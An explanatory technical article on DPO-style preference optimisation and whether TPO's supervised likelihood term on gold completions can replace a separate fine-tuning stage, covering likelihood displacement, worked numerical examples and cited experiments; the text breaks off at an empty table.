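# The supervised likelihood term on gold completions in preference optimisation, and whether it can replace a separate fine-tuning stage

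## Supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs and DPO

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has picked the better one. Training shifts the model towards the preferred answer and away from the other. Developers usually do this after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good answers. Several methods move some of that imitation into preference training by adding a term to the objective that raises the probability of one high-quality answer, the gold completion. Some researchers go further and drop the separate SFT stage. The extra term could improve preference training without being able to replace that stage.

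### The log-probability of a completion

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole completion (the text a model produces in answer to a prompt) is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Such products become tiny very quickly, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

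$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the completion, $T$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The model $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is this sum with its sign flipped, so a lower NLL means a more probable completion.

Take the prompt "The sky is" and the completion " blue.", and suppose the model assigns these probabilities:

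| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| " blue" | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| "." | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| end-of-text marker | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| whole completion | 0.36 | −1.02 |

The NLL is 1.02. If training raises the probability of " blue" from 0.50 to 0.60 and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the NLL drops to 0.84. The least probable token contributes most of the loss, so training can reduce the loss most by raising that token's probability. The summed NLL also grows with length. A 300-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has an NLL of about 67, although the model predicts each token rather well. Some methods therefore average over tokens instead of summing, which changes the weight of the NLL term relative to the rest of the objective.

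### What an SFT stage trains on and what it changes

A base model, which has only been pretrained on large amounts of text, does little besides continue the text it is given. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with more questions about capitals. An instruct model, which has been fine-tuned to follow instructions, answers that the capital is Paris.

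The SFT stage gets from one to the other with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. In the early recipes, people wrote most of these answers, but stronger models now write most of them. The loss is the NLL from above, as in pretraining, except that developers mask the prompt out of the loss so the model learns to predict answers and not users' questions. They also wrap each example in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers showing where the user's message ends and the reply begins. SFT makes smaller updates than pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model family, the peak learning rate went from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

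Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour quickly. Lambert describes a small exercise that fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on human-written demonstrations. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces broken role markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and then stops.

Researchers disagree about how much SFT does beyond this. *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* argues that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that a small set of examples is enough to teach it which format to use. Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples change a model a lot, but thinks LIMA draws the wrong lesson from this, because gains on chat benchmarks don't always carry over to harder skills. Practice has moved towards his view. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, used roughly ten thousand demonstrations, whereas the open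 Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million, partly to lay a foundation for mathematics and coding. A modest imitation term might well replace SFT if SFT only taught format, but a stage that also builds skills from a million examples is much harder to replace.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Demonstrations contain no bad answers, so imitation gives the model no direct signal about what to avoid. Comparisons provide that signal, and they often take less work to collect, since judging which of two answers is better tends to be easier than writing an expert one. A preference dataset consists of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, a chosen completion and a rejected completion. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for an open-source training tool, gives an example with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen completion " blue." and the rejected completion " green."

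To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each completion a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

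If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95 per cent chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing.

### From reward to the DPO loss

Before 2023 the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had two further steps after SFT. Developers fitted a separate reward model to the preference pairs, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from where it started:

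$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over completions sampled from the model $\pi$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

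Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps. They began from a known result, that the best possible model under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right)$$

In words, take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with reward, and rescale so that they sum to one. $Z(x)$ does the rescaling. It is a sum over every possible completion, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute. But the formula can be solved for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt. The awkward $Z(x)$ term is identical for both completions, so it cancels. Put the model in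 training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\pi^*$ stood, take the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choices, and the result is the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset, and the average is now over its pairs. The shift $s(y)$ is the change in a completion's log-probability since the start of training. The loss falls as the chosen completion's shift increases relative to the rejected one's.

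In the sky example, suppose the starting model gives " blue" a probability of 0.50 and " green" 0.05, and the full stop and end marker have the same probabilities after either word. Before the first update, both shifts and their difference are zero, so the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If training then moves " blue" to 0.60 and " green" to 0.01, the chosen completion becomes 1.2 times as likely as before and the rejected one 0.2 times as likely, so the relative shift is a factor of 6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the number inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times \log 6 \approx 0.18$, and the loss is 0.61.

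### Reading the gradient

The gradient gives the direction in which each training step moves the parameters. Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for the reward implicit in the model. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

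Gradient descent on this loss pushes the likelihood of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down for each pair. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for $y_l$ than for $y_w$, and close to 0 when it is much lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model degenerate.

"Wrong" here means wrong relative to the reference model. In the sky example, the model already prefers " blue" to " green" ten to one, but the pair still starts with a weight of exactly one half, like every other pair, because the model has not yet moved from the reference. The gradient also pushes the chosen completion's probability up without guaranteeing that it rises. The loss depends only on the gap between the two completions' shifts in log-probability, and Lambert reports that in practice both completions often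 lose probability. The fall in the chosen completion's probability is called likelihood displacement.

Training on comparisons between chosen and rejected completions adds something that imitating the chosen ones does not. Rafailov and colleagues tested both methods on summarising Reddit posts, starting from an SFT model. Further fine-tuning on the chosen summaries did not significantly improve the model, while DPO produced summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written references about 61 per cent of the time.

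### Why SFT usually comes first

The most obvious reason for supervised fine-tuning is format, since a model has to learn to answer a prompt and then stop. Preference pairs are a poor way to teach this because the DPO gradient subtracts the rejected completion's log-likelihood gradient from the chosen one's, so the contributions from features they share largely cancel. When both completions are well-formed answers, those shared features include the format that a base model lacks.

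SFT also makes good answers probable enough for preference training to work on. The formula for the best model implies that the odds between any two completions equal their odds under the reference model times $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward lead of 1, that factor is about 22,000. If a base model gives a good answer a log-probability 30 below that of some rambling continuation, the answer starts out about ten trillion times less likely, and after the boost it is still about 500 million times less likely. These figures are only illustrative, and real training doesn't reach the exact optimum. The original recipe also samples its preference pairs from the SFT model, and Lambert notes that without basic instruction-following, most of the pipeline, from the collection of preference data onwards, cannot run.

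Finally, SFT supplies the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues set $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to the SFT model whenever they had one. They had none for their dialogue task, so they fine-tuned a base model, Pythia-2.8B, on the chosen completions and ran DPO from there. This fine-tuning used the same NLL loss that later methods add to the preference objective. The stated aim was to bring the completions "within distribution" and reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the unknown model that had produced the data. The experiments don't show whether this step was needed, because DPO starts from a fine-tuned model in all three tasks.

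Later practice departs from part of this reasoning. The chosen completions in the preference data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, come from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, so neither comes from the model being trained. According to Lambert, however, modern RLHF-trained models always go through instruction fine-tuning before the other methods. The 2026 recipes he describes rely far more on reinforcement learning than on DPO but still begin with a general SFT stage. He mentions a partial exception in which reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can start directly from a base model and improve its reasoning, but that training uses answers a program can check rather than preference pairs.

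### Two claims for the NLL term

Adding an NLL term to a preference loss is now a common option. Hugging Face lets users combine DPO-style losses with an imitation loss on the chosen completion, and reproduces a published recipe of three losses in which the imitation loss has the largest weight. *Triple Preference Optimization* (TPO; Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives the term a larger role, in a method presented as taking a pretrained model to a finished one in a single step. TPO trains on three ranked answers per prompt, combining a preference loss that has no reference model with an NLL term on the best answer, weighted by a coefficient α. Removing the reference model removes one of the reasons for SFT, but the model still has to learn the format and assign probability to good answers, and the NLL term is the main candidate for teaching it both.

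Testing whether an NLL term improves preference training requires runs that start from the same model and differ only in that term. Testing whether the term makes the SFT stage unnecessary requires comparing a base model trained in one stage with the term against the same base model taken through SFT and then preference training. An experiment that starts from an instruct model can answer only the first question, because the model has already been through SFT.

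## What a preference loss leaves undetermined

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two completions' log-probabilities, so subtracting 10 from both leaves the loss unchanged, although each completion becomes about 22,000 times less likely. If a model initially gives the chosen completion a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42, training might move them to −35 and −45, as most people would expect, or to −50 and −60, which makes both less likely. The loss is the same in both cases because the gap is 10.

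*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes three ways to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected completions. The chosen completion's probability can rise while the rejected one's falls, both can rise with the chosen one's rising faster, or both can fall with the rejected one's falling faster. Lowering the rejected probability is often the easiest way. Because the loss uses logarithms, halving a rejected completion's probability from 0.10 to 0.05 widens the gap as much as doubling the chosen one's from 0.40 to 0.80. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) plotted the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen completion a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss is lowest where the rejected probability is close to zero, almost regardless of the chosen probability.

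The loss doesn't correct a drop in the chosen completion's probability afterwards either. A pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as the gap widens, and *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) points out that this happens whatever the absolute probabilities are. With β = 0.1, a relative shift of 50 leaves a weight of about 0.007, so if the chosen completion has lost probability by then, the loss does almost nothing to raise it again.

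### One comparison, three answers

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a small example in which this goes wrong. The example has no prompt and three possible answers, a, b and c. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a beat b.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| A solution under DPO | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
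| Solution with log π(a) added | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reference model gives a and b the same probability, so it drops out of the ratio and the DPO loss becomes

$$\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss reaches its minimum of zero when π(b) = 0, for any positive π(a) and any β. A model that splits its probability evenly between a and c therefore fits the data as well as one that gives a 1 per cent and c 99 per cent. Training to zero loss on a correct comparison can leave the model worse than the reference model, since the even split has an average true reward of 0.5 and the reference model had 0.675.

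Adding log π(a) to the objective removes the freedom. The three probabilities must sum to one, and log π(a) is largest when π(a) is one, so π(b) and π(c) must both go to zero. Liu and colleagues build a general theory of overoptimisation around this term, but the example does not need that theory.

The example shows which outcomes the loss permits, but not which one training reaches. Suppose each answer had its own adjustable logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. The DPO gradient would raise a's logit, lower b's by the same amount and leave c's unchanged, so π(a) would climb towards 1 without an extra loss term. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that DPO makes no update at a response that never appears in the data. But a neural network has no separate logit for each answer. Its answers share parameters,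 so an update aimed at a and b also affects c, and it can even make a less likely.

### Likelihood displacement in trained models

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named likelihood displacement and looked for its causes. Earlier researchers had blamed limited model capacity, long answers, large training sets or the preceding SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these by training on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. They trained each model with one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO.

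| Model | Preference | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |

These are averages over ten prompts, taken at the largest drop during training. The large change in the last row is harmless because the model moved from "Yes" to "yes" and still agrees. The change in the first row is harmful because teaching a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it say "Yes". Razin and colleagues found similar results in base models that had skipped SFT, so the SFT stage is not the cause, and one-stage training does not avoid the problem just by omitting it.

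DPO can make both chosen and rejected replies less likely on ordinary chatbot data too. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a small model, Pythia-410M, on human preferences between chatbot replies. DPO lowered the log-likelihood of the rejected replies by 26.35 and that of the chosen ones by 11.90, so the gap widened by 14.45. The log-likelihood of the outputs that were already most likely under the model rose by 5.85. A drop of 11.90 makes a reply roughly 150,000 times less likely, which for a 100-token reply means that each token's probability falls by about 11 per cent on average.

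Probability tends to move towards outputs that were already likely, as *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also argues in a theorem. Part of the reason is the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability raises the logit of each other token in proportion to that other token's current probability, so a token at 0.6 gets sixty times the increase of a token at 0.01. For single-token answers, the upward push on the chosen token cancels this effect. In longer answers, the chosen and rejected texts soon diverge, so the upward and downward pushes apply after different prefixes and no longer cancel.

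A better starting point does not seem to prevent this. When Mouiche and Bahi extended SFT before DPO, the chosen replies still lost 12.20. This suggests that imitation before preference training has a different effect from imitation during it, as in one-stage training.

### Why similar answers make it worse

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to how a network represents its answers. The network turns the prompt into a hidden vector, and each token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. When each response is a single token, DPO pushes the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If those two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of the chosen token's vector, and moving in the remaining direction may raise some third token's logit more than the chosen token's.

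A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows how. The first coordinate measures how negative a word is, and the token vectors stay fixed for simplicity. The chosen token, No, has the vector (2, 1) and the rejected token, Never, has (3, 0), so the hidden vector moves by (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1).

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
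| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

The preference loss has improved, because "No" was 8.5 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 63 times as likely. But the model now says "Yes" three times out of four.

For whole completions, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that they call the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity):

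$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the network's hidden vectors over all token positions in the chosen and rejected completions. The derivation assumes that training can move hidden vectors freely, and it describes only the direction of change at a single moment, so it needed an empirical check. The check used groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, at five levels of the score, with a separate training run for each group. The higher the score, the more the likelihood of the chosen completions fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Two completions can differ in most of their words and still have similar hidden vectors. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls, although Pal and colleagues had proposed it as an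 explanation in *Smaug* (2024).

In the most worrying result, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two instruct models refuse more unsafe requests, and both models refused fewer. Each model generated two answers per prompt, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers had been refusals. These pairs resemble No and Never, since the two answers share the feature that the training was meant to strengthen.

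Adding an NLL term to the DPO loss prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates more than adding the term did. The term therefore helps here, but choosing better pairs would largely avoid the problem.

### When a fall is harmless

A fall in the chosen completion's probability is not necessarily a defect. A huge number of other strings would serve as well as any good answer, and the chosen one may only be the better of two mediocre attempts. A fall can even be a correction. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality* shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the model, so a response whose implied chance is too high should lose probability.

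*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known example of improvement despite displacement. It trained instruct models in rounds. In each round, the current model wrote new prompts and several answers to each, a separate ranking model picked the best and worst answers, and the newly trained model became the reference for the next round. Its version of the DPO loss multiplies the reference model's log-probability gap between the two answers by a constant greater than one, so the model has to widen the gap further on pairs the reference already ranks correctly. Under this loss, benchmark results improved even though the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell.

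Shen and colleagues attribute the fall in the chosen answers' probability to an expected shift in the model's output distribution. The chosen answers were the model's own samples, and a model can hardly change its behaviour without giving less probability to what it currently writes. Their average log-probability was about −108, compared with −362 for the chosen answers that other models had written for UltraFeedback.

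*AIPO* still adds an NLL term on the chosen answer, out of concern, based partly on Pang and colleagues' work on reasoning, that such a rapid decline in likelihood might be unstable. The term slowed the decline and markedly improved results at equal response length, but adding it to the standard DPO loss made only a marginal difference. *AIPO* therefore shows that results can improve despite displacement, but not that displacement is harmless. All these runs began from instruct models, so they don't test whether the NLL term could replace SFT.

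The refusal experiment also used the model's own answers, so on-policy data cannot explain why some falls in likelihood are harmless and others harmful. If anything, on-policy data raises the risk, because answers from the same model resemble each other. Shen and colleagues measured a sentence similarity of 0.86 for self-generated pairs and 0.64 for UltraFeedback pairs.

The effect of displacement depends mostly on which answers gain probability. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those answers are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They suggest that it is often benign for ordinary chat prompts, where many alternatives to a good answer are also acceptable, given how well preference training has worked for general instruction-following. For an unsafe prompt, the main alternative to refusing is complying, so displacement can be catastrophic. A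 developer can't distinguish these cases using the log-probability of the chosen completion, and has to sample from the trained model and read the outputs.

The length of training also matters. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model. The DPO-trained model won 51.8 per cent of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0 per cent after two and 34.7 per cent after four. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63 per cent kept losing it in each of the next three. A loss designed to resist displacement stayed near 51 per cent throughout, so it prevented the decline but didn't clearly improve on the starting model. Because this loss differs from DPO in more than its effect on the chosen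 summaries, the comparison doesn't prove that displacement caused the decline.

### Other ways to hold the chosen completion up

An NLL term is one way to stop the fall in likelihood. Mouiche and Bahi compared several others on Pythia-410M, all starting from an SFT model. IPO aims for a finite gap between the chosen and rejected replies, whereas DPO always rewards a wider one. Cal-DPO ties the implicit rewards to fixed targets. Their own method, Gate-DPO, pushes a rejected reply down less once it is already improbable. The figures are changes in log-likelihood from the SFT model.

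| Method | Gap | Chosen replies | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Methods that keep the probability of chosen completions high end with a smaller gap between chosen and rejected completions than DPO does, so the gap is a poor measure of whether training went well. Cho and colleagues' remedy limits how much the loss can improve by making the rejected completion less likely. On a test of instruction-following, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 23.0 after SFT, 25.3 after DPO and 27.2 with their remedy. These are single runs, but they suggest that in that setting DPO still improved on SFT alone despite its flaw, and that the remedy roughly doubled the improvement.

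### What the reference model restrains

The reference model enters the DPO loss only as one fixed number per pair, the difference between its log-probabilities for the two completions. That number is the baseline for the trained model's own difference. It doesn't keep either of the trained model's log-probabilities near its initial value, although the reference model is meant to keep the trained model near its starting point.

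Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, whose penalty for diverging from the reference model covers only the answers in the dataset. Write $t$ for an answer's probability divided by its reference probability. Each answer then contributes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, t \log t$ to the penalty, which is smallest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$, not at $t = 1$. The two answers in a preference pair can both have this ratio, although all possible answers cannot, because their probabilities must sum to one. If some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high as both, every optimal solution of this second problem reduces both completions, including the preferred one, to 37 per cent of their reference probability or less. The result applies to optimal solutions and does not establish how quickly training approaches them.

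The reference model imposes some restraint, which TPO gives up. DPO weights each pair by how far the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers has moved since training began, whereas a simple reference-free loss uses the gap itself. Suppose a long chosen answer has a log-probability of −150, a short rejected one has −100, and β is 0.1. Under DPO, the pair's weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 once the gap has shifted by 22 in favour of the chosen answer. Without a reference model, the weight starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.1 only after a shift of 72. The model can make this larger shift by lowering the probability of both answers, as long as the rejected one falls further.

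By contrast, a reference-free loss has little effect on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens also reduces the influence of length. But in either case, how strongly the loss updates the model no longer depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point. In TPO, the NLL term on the gold completion is then the only part of the objective that depends on the absolute probability of any answer.

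## The combined loss and what its gradient does

### From an entropy bonus to a preference loss

TPO reaches its preference loss by the same route as DPO but starts from a different objective. DPO's objective penalises a model for moving away from a reference model. Saeidi and colleagues use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning instead, which adds a bonus for spreading probability over many answers:

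$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and about 6.9 for one that picks evenly among 1,000 answers, so the bonus discourages the model from always giving the same high-reward answer. The paper defines entropy as an average over tokens but drops the average in the next line, so the rest of the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole completion.

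The best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

This is DPO's formula without $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, or equivalently with a reference model that gives every string the same probability. The remaining steps are the same as for DPO. Solving for the reward and cancelling $Z(x)$ leaves $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ as the effective reward, and the preference loss follows:

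$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,u(y_w) - u(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad u(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training now needs only one model in memory, but only a low reward can make a garbled string improbable. In DPO's formula, such a string stays improbable because the reference model gives it almost no probability. Suppose a fluent answer has a log-probability of −150 and a garbled one −1,500. With β = 0.01, the implied difference in reward is 13.5, so under the Bradley-Terry model the garbled answer would win about once in 730,000 comparisons. Preference pairs hold little information about fluency, since both answers are usually fluent. In practice, the model's grammar comes from pretraining, and the preference loss does nothing specific to protect it.

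### The gold term is an addition

The derivation ends with the preference loss and contains no gold completion. Saeidi and colleagues add one because, they argue, the entropy objective trains a "pessimistic" model that doesn't learn the preferred responses well. They don't define pessimism, but the complaint resembles the problem described above, that a preference loss can fall without the chosen completion becoming more likely. The full loss is

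$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{gold}} \mid x)]$$

The paper's introduction presents the whole loss as a consequence of the maximum-entropy framework by treating imitation of the gold completion as an entropy, which is hard to defend. Entropy is an average over the model's own completions, and rewarding it spreads probability out, whereas the NLL term concentrates probability on one fixed completion. A model that always produced the gold completion would have the lowest possible NLL but also the lowest possible entropy. The gold term may still be a good idea, but it needs a justification other than this derivation.

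### Three pushes

The gradient of the combined loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\alpha\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{gold}} \mid x) + k\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$$k = \beta\,\sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

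A training step therefore pushes the gold completion up with weight α, the chosen completion up with weight $k$, and the rejected completion down with the same weight $k$. The weight $k$ lies between 0 and β and is largest when the model strongly favours the rejected completion.

Each push also depends on how probable the tokens already are, not only on these weights. Raising a token's log-probability moves its logit by an amount proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is its current probability. A gold token with probability 0.05 gets a push of 0.95α on its logit, while one with probability 0.90 gets only 0.10α. The gold term therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model was unlikely to produce. In a base model, these may include the opening words of a direct reply and the marker that ends it. Preference pairs teach this format badly because both completions share it.

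The downward push, by contrast, does not fade as the rejected completion becomes less likely. The push on a rejected token's logit is 0.95$k$ when the token's probability is 0.05 and 0.999$k$ when it is 0.001. It weakens only when $k$ falls. The NLL term does not change this part of the gradient.

### Summed or averaged

Saeidi and colleagues used β = 0.01 for TPO, and α = 1 when training base models. When the chosen and rejected completions are equally likely, $k$ is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. How this compares with the gold weight of 1 depends on whether the software sums or averages the NLL over tokens. If it sums, each gold token's log-probability has a weight of 1, which is 200 times the 0.005 on each token of the chosen completion. If it averages over a 300-token answer, each has a weight of 1/300, or about 0.0033, slightly less than 0.005. So with the same α, training can be nearly pure imitation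 or can give imitation and preference similar weight.

The paper's formula contains the log-probability of the whole gold completion, so, read literally, the loss is summed over tokens. Hugging Face's *TPO Trainer*, the manual page for an experimental implementation of the method, specifies summed log-probabilities for the preference loss but not how the NLL term is normalised. It calls that term a cross-entropy, and PyTorch's standard cross-entropy function averages over tokens by default. Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*, for a closely related method, lists a "mean" NLL among its logged quantities, although that could be a mean over examples. Averaging therefore seems more likely in the software, but the documentation doesn't confirm it, so anyone copying a value of α should check the loss function in the code first.

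Even "averaged" is ambiguous. Averaging within each answer gives a 100-token answer and a 600-token answer the same total weight, whereas averaging over all gold tokens in a batch weights every token equally, so the longer answer counts six times as much.

The ratio between the weights on the loss terms matters more than their size. Hugging Face's trainer uses AdamW by default, which rescales updates by the typical size of recent gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by ten would barely change training. Multiplying only α by ten would change the ratio, and therefore the direction of every step.

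The length-controlled variant, TPO-L, divides each log-probability in the preference loss by the completion's length and requires the chosen completion to win by a margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TPO\text{-}L}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \tfrac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}$$

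(The printed formula has the opposite sign on the gold term, which is surely a misprint, since it would train the model to avoid the gold completion.) Dividing by length makes the preference push much weaker unless β is raised, but for Llama-3 base models the paper lists β = 0.01 for both TPO and TPO-L. With 300-token answers, that gives each chosen token a weight of at most 0.00003 in TPO-L, about a hundredth of the gold weight even if the NLL is averaged. TPO-L would then be close to plain supervised fine-tuning on the gold completions. The listed value may be wrong, though, because Saeidi and colleagues report that raising γ changed benchmark scores considerably, and with β = 0.01, raising γ from 1.5 to 10 would strengthen the preference push by only about a fifth.

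### How the balance shifts during training

The preference weight falls as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, while α stays fixed. The table shows this for β = 0.01, α = 1 and a 300-token gold completion. In the table, the gap is the chosen completion's log-probability minus the rejected one's.

| Gap | Preference weight $k$ | Gold weight relative to $k$, summed | Gold weight relative to $k$, averaged |
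|---|---|---|---|
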